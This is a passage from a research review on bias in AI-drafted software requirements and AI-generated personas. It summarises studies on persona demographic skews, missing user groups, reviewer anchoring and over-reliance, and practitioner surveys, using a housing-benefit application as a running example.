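None of the story sets was complete. The researchers attribute this to the short abstracts and to their own limit of ten stories, which is surely right, since ten sentences can hardly describe a whole system. The result therefore doesn't show that the models are bad at completeness, or whose needs were left out. The quality framework counts a set as complete if building it would give an application with all its features, so a set without a login page gets the same failing score as a set without any provision for blind users.

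Another criterion even works against including more people, because it rewards sets whose stories do not conflict. Gemini did worst on it, with 85% of its stories free of conflict, against 96% for the other two models. Yamani and colleagues trace the difference to Gemini's emphasis on ethics. The privacy advocate's story, for instance, clashed with one for a researcher who wanted real-time data on the children, so deleting the advocate's story would have raised the score.

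### Comparisons with human authors

The largest comparison with human-written stories, *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* (Quattrocchi, Pasquale and colleagues, 2025), repeats a classroom experiment with models in place of people. In the original, 30 students interviewed a pretend customer about software for running a summer camp and then wrote user stories. The customer answered from a list of 53 existing stories that the students could not see. In the repeat, 30 copies of each of ten models played the students and another copy played the customer. The models wrote 13,958 stories in all.

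Coverage is the share of the 53 reference stories for which a source produced a close match. A program calculated how similar two texts were and counted them as a close match if the score was above a threshold. People checked 40 pairs above the threshold and agreed that 29 had the same meaning. Diversity is the share of one author's stories that have no close match in another author's set, averaged over all pairs of students or all pairs of copies of the same model.

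| Source | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 52.8% | 98.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 96.2% | 44.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 96.2% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4 | 75.5% | 62.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5% | 73.4% |

Every model beat the students on coverage, but the comparison favors the models. The customer model had the reference stories in its prompt and could pass on their wording almost unchanged, while the students wrote up a conversation in their own words. Differences in wording also explain some of the students' very high diversity, but the gap is still large. More than half of the stories from one run of Claude 3 Sonnet had a close match in another run, so running the model again is a poor substitute for asking a second person. In *From Reviews to Requirements* (2026), three models that turned app reviews into user stories likewise produced readable text with a lot of overlap. Such overlap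 can make a draft look thorough, for example when it contains five versions of the photo-upload story.

Coverage could reveal an excluded group only if the reference list includes that group's needs and somebody reports the score for them separately. Suppose a list has 50 needs, four of which belong to applicants without smartphones. A draft that covers only the other 46 needs scores 92%, although it covers none of those applicants' needs. If the list also omits those four needs, the same draft scores 100%.

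For their other quality measures, Quattrocchi and colleagues deliberately chose criteria that apply to one story at a time, so these measures could not reveal an omission. A story had to describe a specific feature, give a clear reason, state a problem without dictating the solution, use clear language and not contradict itself. The human-written stories passed more often than the models' stories. Claude 3 Opus applied these criteria about as consistently as the human judges, so a team could automate the check. The city's stories about photographing payslips and getting text messages would probably pass that check.

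Scoring whole documents does not work much better. In *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*, most of the models, which were small and are now old, scored 4 out of 5 for completeness and 4 or 5 for clarity, but only 2 or 3 for fidelity and conciseness. So a document can read well and seem complete but be less faithful than it looks.

Researchers do find omissions when they check a model's output against requirements that people wrote. *Exploring the Use of LLMs for Requirements Specification* (2025) did this at an IT consulting company, matching the analysts' user stories by hand against those that GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama wrote from project documents. Some of the analysts' stories had no counterpart from any model, because the documents did not contain enough information. The analysts presumably had that information from other sources.

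Tools that look for unstated needs might close part of this gap. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) presents LENS, which uses interview transcripts and information about an organisation's existing tools to infer requirements that nobody mentioned. Domain experts thought 75% of these would usefully automate work or save time. Those are reasonable goals for a business, but a paper form for housing benefit would score badly on them because it saves the city no time.

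A model can also start from the affected person's own words. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), stakeholders write the requirements and the model revises them. Unterbusch, Frattini and colleagues (2026) report in *Adapt the Object to the Subject* that the revised versions were clearer and closer to what the stakeholders meant. If the city asked a tenant who applies from the library to write one story, the need would be in the specification from the start, and the model would only have to edit the wording.

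### What is known about current models

Nearly all of these results come from models that are long outdated. No published study appears to have tested requirements drafted by the leading models of late 2026 for accessibility, gender, culture or language. Newer models may well include a screen-reader requirement without being asked, since even Gemini 1.5 Flash could write one after a follow-up. It is harder to guess whether they would also include a requirement for the library computer.

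The most recent relevant test, by Unterbusch and colleagues, used GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. Each of 31 practitioners described their field and a system in a few words, and the model wrote 20 requirements for it. The practitioners rated these as more representative than requirements from public datasets, but "representative" meant that they could imagine meeting the requirement in their own work, so the rating measures familiarity. A draft based on a developer's assumption that everyone has a phone would feel familiar too. The prompt also said the set did not have to be complete, so the experiment could not show which users the model tends to leave out.

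## Personas and simulated users produced by AI

The city may not find a tenant who applies from the library and has time to write a user story, but its developer can ask a model to invent one in seconds. The model can write a persona for the team to read, or play the persona while the team asks questions.

*Teaching Agile Requirements Engineering* (Schön, Neumann and Silva da Silva, 2026) describes a university exercise that closely resembles the housing case. Students collected requirements for a public administration app by interviewing three stakeholders played by a chatbot: an administration specialist, a citizen concerned with accessibility and a power user from a large city. They then had AI turn the answers into user stories. The stories sounded plausible, so several groups saw no need to refine them, but they were too superficial to build from and had no measurable acceptance criteria.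 When the teachers adapted the prompt to newer models, the personas became so efficient and asked so few questions that the interviews ended quickly. The teachers consider AI personas better suited to the classroom than to real development.

Researchers also use models to simulate users when they test other AI tools. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), a model answers a coding tool's questions about what to build, using a detailed requirements document that people have checked. Styles such as "Vague Requester" and "Mind Changer" vary how the simulated user expresses needs, but the needs all come from the document, so a tool can score well without asking about a group that the document omits. *UXAgent* (2025) goes further by having simulated participants use a website as if they were in a usability test.

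*Using AI for User Representation* (Salminen, Amin and Jansen, 2025) analysed 83 persona-generation prompts from 27 research articles. Of the 17 articles whose prompts indicated a number of personas, 12 asked for one. About 41% of the articles limited the length, and only 22% used more than one model. The prompts requested 150 attributes, 78 of them demographic. Age came up 16 times, needs and goals twice each, and digital literacy once. Three-quarters of the articles inserted data or variables into the prompt, though not necessarily data about real users. Companies may well work differently from researchers, but a prompt that supplies only an age and a gender leaves the model to fill in the rest, which invites stereotyping.

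### From a trait to a requirement

Suppose the developer asks for a 74-year-old applicant, and the model invents Helga, a widow who is "easily overwhelmed by forms". The prompt said nothing about forms. A team, or another model, could then turn the persona into a requirement like this:

- Trait: Helga is easily overwhelmed by forms.
- Goal: she wants to answer as few questions as possible.
- User story: "As an older applicant, I want a short form, so that I do not give up halfway."
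- Requirement: "WHEN the applicant is over 70, THE SYSTEM SHALL skip the optional questions."

One optional question is about disability costs, which can increase the benefit. A 74-year-old retired bookkeeper who could have completed the whole form in ten minutes now gets less money than a 69-year-old with the same rent and disability.

Each step follows reasonably from the last, and the final requirement is clear, testable and apparently considerate. But it no longer mentions anyone being overwhelmed, so a reviewer who sees only the requirement cannot tell that it depends on a trait the model made up. If the city had interviewed the bookkeeper, it might have learned that the questions were easy but the grey text was unreadable. The same steps would then have led to a requirement for larger text, available to applicants of any age.

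### The wrong mix of people

A set of personas can misrepresent the tenants even if each persona is believable. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models given no information about the person they are simulating lean towards the views of younger, better-educated and more liberal people.

Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, tested which people models invent when they have to choose the demographics themselves. They gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked for a person to match each one, including gender, race, religion and other details. They repeated this ten times, and the averages were:

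| Model | Women | Men | Non-binary | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 9% | 0.1% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 45% | 29% | 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 9% | 3% | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 78% | 0% | 99% |

Under 1% of each model's personas were Black, and none were Muslim or Jewish. Their average age was between 28 and 32, and most lived in big American cities. The results barely changed between runs, so generating another batch would not have corrected these skews.

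GPT-4o filled in the questionnaires while simulating a group of young people, mostly women, with an average age of about 19, so the personas' youth is weak evidence of bias. But all five models received the same answers, and one produced only men while two others produced about ten women for every man. Much of the gender mix must therefore come from the model.

In a second test, the researchers changed the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a scale associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of non-binary personas rose from 29% to 89% with GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% with Claude, but stayed below 1% with the other three models. Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links the trait to these identities. A team that asks for "an aggressive applicant" when planning staff safety, or a dishonest one when planning fraud checks, might get a stereotype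 of a minority in the same way.

Even if the demographics are right, the model can add bias when it fills in a persona's other details. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, drew 1,000 people per US state from census data that combined age, sex, race and state. Six open models then added details. In one version, they chose details such as income and education from fixed lists. In another, they also wrote open-ended traits such as political views. In the last, they wrote a free description. The researchers generated about a million personas in total, and a model answered questions as each one, including how that persona would vote.

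The personas with only census data came closest to the real votes. When Llama 3.1 70B simulated the 2024 election, the electorate moved left as the personas included more model-written detail, until the Democratic candidate won every state. The drift was similar for 2016 and 2020, and it persisted when one model wrote the personas and a different one answered for them. Li and colleagues found one model, Yi-34B, that leaned right instead.

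The experiment had no comparison group of personas with an equal amount of true detail, so it cannot fully separate the effect of invented detail from the effect of more detail. However, the personas' wording suggests that the invention matters. Descriptions became more positive as models wrote more, with many words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and hardly any mention of hardship. On everyday questions, the more detailed personas were also more likely to prefer an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one. The researchers had no human answers to compare these with, but such personas would poorly represent people who need help paying their rent.

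### Flattened portrayals of a group

A model that includes a demographic group can still misrepresent it and make its members seem more alike than they are. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) shows this by comparing four models with 3,200 people in the United States. The models answered nine questions while playing members of 16 demographic groups, and people from those groups answered the same questions.

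*Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at one group through Persona-L, a tool that creates personas of people with Down syndrome and lets designers chat with them. Before the model answers, the tool looks up relevant material in a collection of real accounts, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Ten caregivers and specialists each created three personas, chatted with one and discussed it in sessions of 60 to 80 minutes.

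Participants found much of the personas' content accurate, including the references to visual schedules, checklists and Taylor Swift. The tone was the main problem. One participant said, "Everything has an exclamation point," and several objected that the personas were always happy and never described a struggle. The personas also spoke far too fluently. One participant thought they sounded like someone applying for a job, and another wanted no ten-letter words.

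Even a seemingly harmless stereotype, such as cheerfulness, can cause a team to miss requirements. A persona who never gets frustrated gives the team no reason to let applicants save a half-finished form and return to it the next day. The team may also overlook the need for plain language in the form if the persona speaks in long, polished sentences.

Some of the stereotyping came from Persona-L's menus, which offered no age above 40 because the tool's data covered people aged 10 to 40. Participants took this limit as an outdated assumption about how long people with Down syndrome live. A designer using the tool for a benefits service could not have created a 55-year-old applicant.

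### Too little variation within a group

Even a model that gets a group's average right can leave out the people far from it. Suppose 100 elderly tenants rate their comfort with online forms from 1 to 5, and 20 of them choose each number. The average is 3. If a model simulates 100 such tenants and answers 2 ten times, 3 eighty times and 4 ten times, the average is still 3, but the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) falls from 2 to 0.2. No simulated tenant answers 1, so a team relying on the simulation would see no reason to offer a paper form to the 20 tenants who cannot use an online one.

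In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) call this tendency the "average persona" and attribute it to training that rewards common text over rare text. In one of their examples, a game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human choices, 33, 50 and 66, but chose other numbers much less often than people do. Varied personas do not guarantee varied behaviour either. In a simulated evacuation, individuals with different personas took surprisingly similar paths.

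They also reviewed 21 simulation studies from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen compared the model's answers with real data of some kind, and all 14 checked the average. Only nine checked the spread, and seven of those found less of it than among real people. None of the 21 reported a spread that matched real people's. The studies cover economics, politics and social networks, but the missing spread is probably a bigger problem for requirements, because a team is least likely to forget the needs of an average tenant.

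### Why a general bias test is a poor guide

A city might hope to avoid these faults by choosing a model that scores well on a standard bias test. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) checked whether this works. They introduced RUTEd ("Realistic Use and Tangible Effects") evaluation, which tests a model on a task that people really use it for, where bias could cause identifiable harm.

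They took 40 occupations and measured gender bias in seven models, first with standard tests. One measured how likely "he" or "she" was to follow a phrase such as "accountant is", and another whether the model could tell whom a pronoun referred to. The models then wrote bedtime stories, exercises for learners of English, and user personas for people in the same occupations. Two of the measures were:

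skew = average of (share of men − share of women)

neutrality = average of |share of men − share of women|

The vertical bars mean the sign is ignored. If a model makes every nurse a woman and every engineer a man, the differences cancel out and the skew over these two jobs is 0, but the neutrality score is 1, the worst possible. A set of personas can therefore contain equal numbers of men and women and still be completely stereotyped. A third measure was how closely the results matched the stereotype for each job.

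Among the three Llama 2 models, the middle-sized one was the least biased on all three measures in the standard tests. In nine comparisons across three writing tasks, it was the least biased only twice, and never for personas. A model picked at random would be the least biased in three of the nine on average. The results for the four PaLM models were similar. Results also differed from one writing task to another, so a model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still write biased personas.

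The study covers only gender and occupation, uses old models, and does not establish why the tests disagree. One plausible reason is that a persona involves many linked choices, such as name, education and hobbies, while the standard tests examine only a word or two. Another is that models use different pronouns when the wording resembles a bias test, as Gao and Kreiss found. Whatever the reason, the city should generate a few hundred personas with its own prompt and count how often each group appears.

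### The case for using them

That check is affordable because personas are cheap to produce. Amidei and colleagues spent about $452 on experiments that produced more than 80,000 personas, or roughly half a cent each. Interviewing a single tenant costs far more, and recruiting may take weeks.

Readers also tend to like AI personas. *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) cites one study in which people found no significant difference in quality between AI personas and human-made ones, and another in which users found AI personas realistic. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) describes a case study at a design agency where participants had trouble telling the two apart, especially when the personas were for a company that makes door and window fittings. These are judgements of how convincing a persona is, not how accurate it is, and someone who has never met a tenant on housing benefit would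 probably find Helga convincing too.

The better argument for AI-generated personas is that teams would often have no persona otherwise. *The Impostor is Among Us* raises the possibility that models could simulate the requirements of hard-to-reach groups, and *Putting a Face to the Issue* (2026) presents a persona tool meant to get open-source developers to start thinking about users. If a model invents a blind applicant and a developer then tries the form with a screen reader, the persona has done some good even if half its details are wrong, because it led the developer to check the need against something real. The danger is that a team will accept the persona's answers in place of such a check.

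In *She was useful, but a bit too optimistic*, Deep, Bharadhidasan and Kocaballi (2025) provide evidence of both the benefit and the danger. They had eight professional designers talk to "Alice", a restaurant owner played by GPT-4 through a voice interface, to research her needs, develop ideas and get comments on a prototype. The designers rated her highly for usefulness and relevance. They liked not having to recruit or schedule anyone, and one said that Alice could show quite quickly where users would get stuck.

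However, they gave their lowest ratings for diversity of perspective and for avoiding repetition. They worried about biased or incomplete information and about relying on one persona. Alice's comments on the prototype sometimes described features it did not have and missed some of its actual features. Above all, she agreed with nearly everything. For example, she welcomed a two-hour session on organic farming in her restaurant and a reward scheme for returned packaging, without mentioning staff or costs. One designer pointed out that the negative feedback in ordinary usability tests is often the helpful part.

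In the housing case, a developer who asks a simulated tenant whether photographing payslips would be convenient will very likely be told yes. The transcript then looks like evidence of demand. UXAgent avoids this problem by limiting simulated participants to a trial run, which lets researchers fix the design of a study before real people take part.

### Do the remedies work?

Telling the model to be neutral is the easiest remedy, but Li and colleagues tried several such prompts and saw no substantial difference.

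Drawing the demographics from a census works better, as the election results show, and it addresses the problem of having the wrong mix of people. But the attributes have to come from data that show how they occur together. For example, if 20% of tenants are over 70, 15% have no smartphone, and the city draws the two attributes separately, about 3 personas in 100 will be over 70 and have no smartphone. If half of the tenants over 70 actually have no smartphone, the correct number is 10 in 100. Published census tables often give only the separate percentages, and they describe residents in general, not people who need housing benefit.

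A persona built from census data also has too little detail to base a requirement on. Age, sex, race and state don't show where a person would have trouble with a form, and when a model adds the missing details, the skew returns. Proportional sampling may also be the wrong aim. Ten personas drawn at random have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of including nobody from a group that makes up a tenth of the tenants. For requirements, it makes more sense to write one persona for each known obstacle, even if few people face it.

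Real interviews can supply the details. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness* reports that models represent individuals more accurately when given transcripts of interviews with those people. It also warns that a persona of a named living person can raise data protection problems, which a city would have to take seriously for people on benefits. *Putting a Face to the Issue* cites research in which people and AI together produced more representative personas than either did alone. According to Wu, Wang and colleagues, the work is divided most effectively when people first organise and interpret the user data and the model then summarises it.

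Persona-L had a cheerful tone despite its real data, though, and real data cannot represent people who are missing from them. If the city has interviewed tenants without smartphones, it already knows that they need another way to apply. A persona then helps the team remember this during development, as personas did long before AI.

Automatic detection of stereotypes is probably less promising than the published results suggest. Wu, Wang and colleagues added a detector to Persona-L that highlights stereotyped sentences and explains why. It achieved an F1 score of 99% for Down syndrome stereotypes. But the examples came from 30 sentences that GPT-4 had expanded into about 500 more, and only 34 of these were in the test set, so the score mostly shows that the detector recognises variations on the same few sentences. The detector also judges one sentence at a time, so it can miss a stereotype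 that appears only when every sentence about a persona is cheerful.

The caregivers and specialists noticed the tone and the age limit, which was not in the text. They did not always agree, for example on how to define a stereotype. One thought that jobs such as waiter were unrealistic for most people with Down syndrome, an opinion that others might well call a stereotype. No one with Down syndrome took part, so the study shows what people close to the group can catch, and the group's own members might have objected to different things. The city is in an easier position because most of its tenants can speak for themselves. A tenants' association could read a dozen personas in an evening, and one of its members may know someone who applies from the library.

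## What human reviewers catch in AI-drafted requirements

The tenants' association could also read the draft specification. To catch bias, a reviewer has to doubt statements that sound clear and kind, such as the user story about sending an elderly applicant's messages to her son. The reviewer also has to notice what is missing, such as a way to apply without a smartphone. Both require some knowledge of the tenants. Someone who has never met an older applicant may find the story about the son plausible, and someone whose friends all have smartphones has little reason to think of the library computer.

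No published experiment appears to have measured how often reviewers find bias in AI-drafted requirements. The closest test used stories written by people. In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) had 27 pairs of students prioritise 24 user stories about a bank's loan system. Eight of the stories risked unfairness, such as one that singled out applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny. Although told to lower the priority of anything discriminatory, the pairs gave the lowest rating ("do not implement") to an average of only 4.7 of the eight, and the highest to about 1.4. One pair said it had prioritised "what maximizes profit".

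Pairs with at least one LGBTQIA+ student gave the lowest rating to an average of 5.2 of the eight unfair stories, against 4.3 for the other pairs. But they gave top priority to only 1.7 of the eight stories that promoted fairness, against 2.2 for the other pairs. The researchers had asked about several personal characteristics and chose to analyse sexual orientation because it split the pairs almost evenly. They ran no significance tests because the sample was small. The difference on unfair stories fits the idea that people who have experienced exclusion recognise it more easily, but it is weak evidence.

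All the unfairness in that exercise was in the text, so nobody had to notice a missing story. Evidence on whether people notice what is missing comes from another field. *Racial bias in AI training data* (2025) reports three online experiments in which 769 people saw a prototype that recognises emotions in faces. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes training pictures in which every happy face was white and every unhappy face was Black. Most participants did not see such imbalances as a sign of bias, and judged the system by how well it performed. Black participants saw more bias when all the unhappy faces were Black. As with the three housing stories, people could spot the problem only by looking at the whole set.

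### Over-reliance and anchoring

Over-reliance means accepting a tool's output without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a closely related tendency, automation bias, which has led people in aviation and monitoring jobs to act on a system's wrong advice and overlook problems it failed to flag. Anchoring means that a person's judgement stays too close to the first figure or wording they see. Even a careful reviewer can be anchored, and might add a file-size limit and better error messages to the photo-upload story without asking whether the applicant has a phone.

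There is little evidence of either in requirements work. In *A Large Language Model as a Support Tool for User Story Creation*, Garcia, Figueiredo and colleagues had 28 students write user stories with and without ChatGPT. With ChatGPT, the average time fell from 12 minutes to 6, and the average grade rose from 7.0 to 8.8 out of 10. However, 12 students mentioned depending on it too much, 10 mentioned generic solutions, and some said they accepted its answers without reading them. The two professors who graded the work agreed only modestly with each other, so the size of the improvement in grades is doubtful. The students' comments also don't measure how many errors they let through. Students who knew more about requirements took longer with ChatGPT, perhaps because they corrected more of its output.

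*Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity* (2019) provides the closest evidence of anchoring in requirements work. It reports two experiments, neither involving AI, in which calling a set of wishes "requirements" led designers to produce less original but more practical designs. An AI tool that writes "THE SYSTEM SHALL" in front of a guess may have a similar effect, because the guess then looks like something the city has already decided.

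Other fields provide stronger evidence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made estimates first on their own and then with AI advice. The advice had nearly as much weight in the final estimate as the expert's own first judgement. An expert who first said 20 and then saw a suggestion of 60 would end up near 40. Experts moved toward the advice whether it made their estimates better or worse, and the effect seemed stronger under time pressure.

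Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When later ones were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Reviewers may come to trust a draft specification in the same way, after reading correct requirements for the login page and the text messages, and then miss an error in the requirements that affect the elderly applicant.

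The study most relevant to bias, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), is about hiring. It asked people to choose three of five job candidates. Four were similarly qualified, two of them white and two from one other racial group, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. After exclusions, the analysis covered 528 people and 1,526 choices. Without AI advice, people chose white and other candidates at similar rates. When a simulated AI recommended only candidates from one group, people favoured that group about 85% to 90% of the time. When the bias was more moderate, modelled on real language models, people's choices closely matched the AI's bias. The advice swayed even some people who rated it as poor, so telling reviewers to be sceptical may not be enough.

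These were online participants with four minutes per choice, but professionals may not do much better. EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, describes an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were just as likely to follow an AI's advice whether or not it was designed to be fair.

A person reviewing a specification has a different task, with many pages to read and often no single right answer. Code review is the closest parallel in the length and type of material. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs, sometimes starting from an automatically generated review. They considered most of the issues in the generated reviews valid, and those reviews strongly influenced where they looked. If a tool lists only software errors as possible problems, a reviewer who starts from that list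 may spend the whole review on those errors.

### Inspecting requirements with ChatGPT

Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, tested whether AI help makes people better at finding flaws in requirements. After a lesson on inspection, 34 bachelor's students in computer engineering at the University of Florence checked two video game specifications, one week apart. The first, for Arkanoid, had 40 requirements and 21 known flaws, and the second, for Snake, had 39 and 19. The researchers had planted some of these flaws and agreed on a list of correct answers.

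The experiment had a crossover design, so every student worked both with and without ChatGPT. One group of 17 used ChatGPT only in the second session, and the other 17 used it only in the first. The researchers matched the groups on students' self-rated skill at inspection and at using language models. For each requirement, the students marked any flaw they saw and judged whether it was harmful, meaning likely to make readers understand the requirement differently. They had no time limit.

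| Outcome | Effect of using ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Finding flaws (F1 score) | About 8% lower, with overlapping uncertainty ranges |
| Judging whether the flaws found were harmful | Virtually none |
| Time taken | No significant difference |

The uncertainty ranges are 95% credibility intervals, which have a 95% chance of containing the true average if the statistical model is right. The intervals overlap for both time taken and accuracy. Broccia and colleagues treat the overlap in time as a sign that ChatGPT made no significant difference, but they still conclude that it harmed accuracy. A safer conclusion is that ChatGPT probably did not help these students and may have made them somewhat less accurate.

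They also report that students learned less if they started with ChatGPT. Between the two sessions, accuracy improved by about 12% in the group that began without it and about 7% in the group that began with it (6% in the paper's summary). These are model estimates that hold ChatGPT use constant. In fact, every student used ChatGPT in only one session, so the experiment cannot cleanly separate slower learning from ChatGPT's direct effect on accuracy in that session. Everyone also inspected Arkanoid first and Snake second, so part of the general improvement may be because Snake was easier.

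Broccia and colleagues suggest that over-reliance on ChatGPT may explain the lower accuracy, but they did not measure over-reliance. The students reported roughly how many requirements they had used ChatGPT for, and this number had no visible effect on accuracy. The measure is crude, but it does not support the explanation. ChatGPT's suggestions may just have been poor or distracting.

The experiment has further limits as evidence about bias in AI-drafted requirements. The students were beginners, the models were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the specifications were simple documents written by people. The nine types of flaw included vague pronouns, passive voice, subjective words such as "user-friendly", and contradictory numbers, but none involved fairness or missing requirements. The experiment is therefore evidence about whether AI-assisted review is reliable, but it did not directly test whether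 reviewers notice bias.

Today's models would probably find many more of these flaws, so a student who accepted every suggestion might now score better than one working alone. But those models might still share the draft's assumption that everyone has a smartphone.

Broccia and colleagues advise against using a model as the main aid when first looking for defects, and suggest using it afterwards. The evidence on anchoring supports this order. In the housing case, the reviewers could list the kinds of people who apply, and how each would apply, before opening the draft. They could then compare the draft with a list the model did not write.

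### When people check their own requirements

In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, the reviewers had such a comparison because they had written the original requirements. Each of 26 software students and professionals in Germany wrote five user stories for a new programming tool, the kind of software they used themselves. GPT-4o revised the stories using details such as the person's age, gender, education and experience. The participants then compared each of the 130 revisions with their original.

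Participants typically rated the revised story "better" for matching their intention, readability, clarity of the reason given and lack of ambiguity. In 43% of cases, they said the revision added something important that they had not written down, and in 35% that it helped them understand their need. They found factual or logical errors in seven revisions. When asked about weaknesses, nine comments mentioned a loss of meaning or focus, or a drift off topic, although 20 of the 26 participants said that no important detail had been lost.

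These results look much better than those of Broccia and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. The students in Florence had to match a list of correct answers, while the authors in Germany said what they thought of the revisions. The authors also knew that an AI had written the revisions, which may have made some more generous and others more critical.

Still, people are likely to be better at reviewing their own requirements, because they know what they meant and can recognise a change of meaning that would look fine to anyone else. If a model changed "I want to apply from the library" to "I want to apply from any device", a developer might see an improvement. The tenant who wrote it would know that the library computer logs users out after 30 minutes, so the form has to save their answers. Writing first also lets people form their own view before they see the model's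 wording.

Knowledge of the subject also seems to matter. The ten more experienced participants found six of the seven errors in their 50 revisions, while the other 16 found one error in their 80. Nobody independently checked the less experienced participants' revisions, so these may have contained fewer errors, or the participants may have missed some. The researchers warn that the results may not carry over to people who find it harder to put their needs into words, including patients and elderly users.

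The 43% figure also has two possible explanations. The model may have found needs that people had forgotten to mention, or it may have suggested plausible needs that people then accepted as their own. The second would be a form of anchoring, which is a particular risk when the model is given the person's age and gender, because it could add a stereotyped need, such as help from a son, to an older woman's story. The researchers did not test how these details affected the revisions.

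Even a perfect review of this kind covers only the people who take part. Everyone in the study already used programming tools, and each person judged only their own five stories, so nobody had to consider whose stories were missing. If the city recruits its reviewers through the benefits app, each may correctly approve their own requirements while the specification still offers no way to apply without a smartphone.

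Adding reviewers helps only if they know different things. Suppose each reviewer has a 70% chance of missing this gap. If those chances are independent, two reviewers will both miss it 49% of the time, and five will all miss it 17% of the time. But if they miss it because none of them knows anyone without a smartphone, five reviewers may do no better than one. The city would gain more by replacing one of the five with a librarian who helps people fill in the form, or with someone who needs that help.

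## What organisations say they do to manage bias

Whoever runs the project decides whether to add the librarian to the review, how much time the reviewers get, and whether the release can wait if they find a gap. Nearly all the evidence on how organisations handle such decisions comes from surveys and interviews in which practitioners describe their own work. Two of the surveys cover the use of AI to write requirements. The other studies are about fairness in software that contains AI, such as a model that scores loan applications, so only some of their findings apply to a city that wants help drafting a specification.

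### Teams that use AI to write requirements

*AI for Requirements Engineering* (2025) reports a survey of 55 software practitioners, 32 of whom (58.2%) used AI for requirements. Those 32 reported the following practices:

| Practice | People (of 32) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Having people review and approve AI suggestions | 26 | 81.2% |
| Letting people correct or override AI-generated requirements | 23 | 71.9% |
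| Checking AI-generated requirements for accuracy and reliability | 22 | 68.8% |
| Training the team to use AI responsibly | 19 | 59.4% |
| Following data privacy rules | 19 | 59.4% |
| Making AI recommendations explainable and transparent | 18 | 56.2% |
| Assessing the level of risk | 12 | 37.5% |
| Keeping records of AI-generated requirements | 12 | 37.5% |
| Telling users when AI is helping with requirements | 12 | 37.5% |
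| Protecting AI tools and data from security risks | 11 | 34.4% |

The three most common practices mostly involve someone reading one suggested requirement at a time and approving, correcting or rejecting it. A team doing a risk assessment reviews the whole project, so it is more likely to notice that no requirement covers tenants without smartphones. Only 12 of the 32 reported doing a risk assessment.

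None of the ten practices is a specific check for bias, but some teams may still check for it. The questionnaire may not have included that option, and some teams may treat bias as part of accuracy and reliability.

The paper's account of practitioners' difficulties mentions managing bias only once, in a list with cost and scalability. But some respondents described bias without using the word. They complained that AI relies on common data and so omits unusual requirements, that it turns specific needs into generic ones, and that some teams consult a model instead of their customers. Any of these problems could leave a tenant who applies from the library out of a specification.

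With only 32 respondents, the percentages are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about 23% to 55% for 12 out of 32, and about 65% to 91% for 26 out of 32. Human review is probably more common than risk assessment among people like these, but the order of the practices in the middle of the table could easily be due to chance. The intervals also assume a random sample, whereas the researchers recruited people through Slack, LinkedIn and personal contacts. Only one respondent had the title of requirements engineer, and two worked in the public sector.

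It is also unclear what respondents meant by review. Someone who only skims specifications, as some practitioners did in the study by Agarwal and colleagues, might still tick "having people review and approve AI suggestions". Respondents said in 2025 that AI worked alone in only 5.4% of the requirements techniques they used, but that share has probably risen because spec-driven tools have spread quickly since then.

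For *Opportunities and Limitations of GenAI in RE* (2026), Hess, Vogelsang and colleagues worked with a special interest group of the International Requirements Engineering Board, which certifies requirements engineers, to survey practitioners. About 130 people started the questionnaire between November 2024 and March 2025, and 57 finished it. The researchers also analysed the incomplete answers. Most respondents were in Europe and worked for large companies.

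About 66% had used generative AI to write or model specifications, 59% to elicit requirements, 42% to analyse and negotiate them, 39% to validate them and 14% to manage them over time.

People who had not used AI for requirements, or had met obstacles to using it, most often cited ethical and legal concerns, followed by lack of knowledge, weak organisational support and poor results. When respondents could choose up to three threats or limitations, they most often chose hallucinations (content the model makes up) and over-reliance. Bias was not in the top two, but respondents could have been worried about it and still left it out because they had only three choices. When asked about the skills that requirements engineers will need, respondents included the ability to spot errors, biases and hallucinations.

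Hess and colleagues also asked how useful and how harmful AI was for particular tasks. Respondents saw little harm in using it to draft specifications or look for gaps, and more in using it to weigh trade-offs or build agreement between stakeholders. The low harm rating for gap analysis is questionable, because a model that shares the draft's assumptions may find no gaps and give the team false confidence. The team would have little reason to call this harmful, since the people affected are not there to object.

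### Teams that build AI systems

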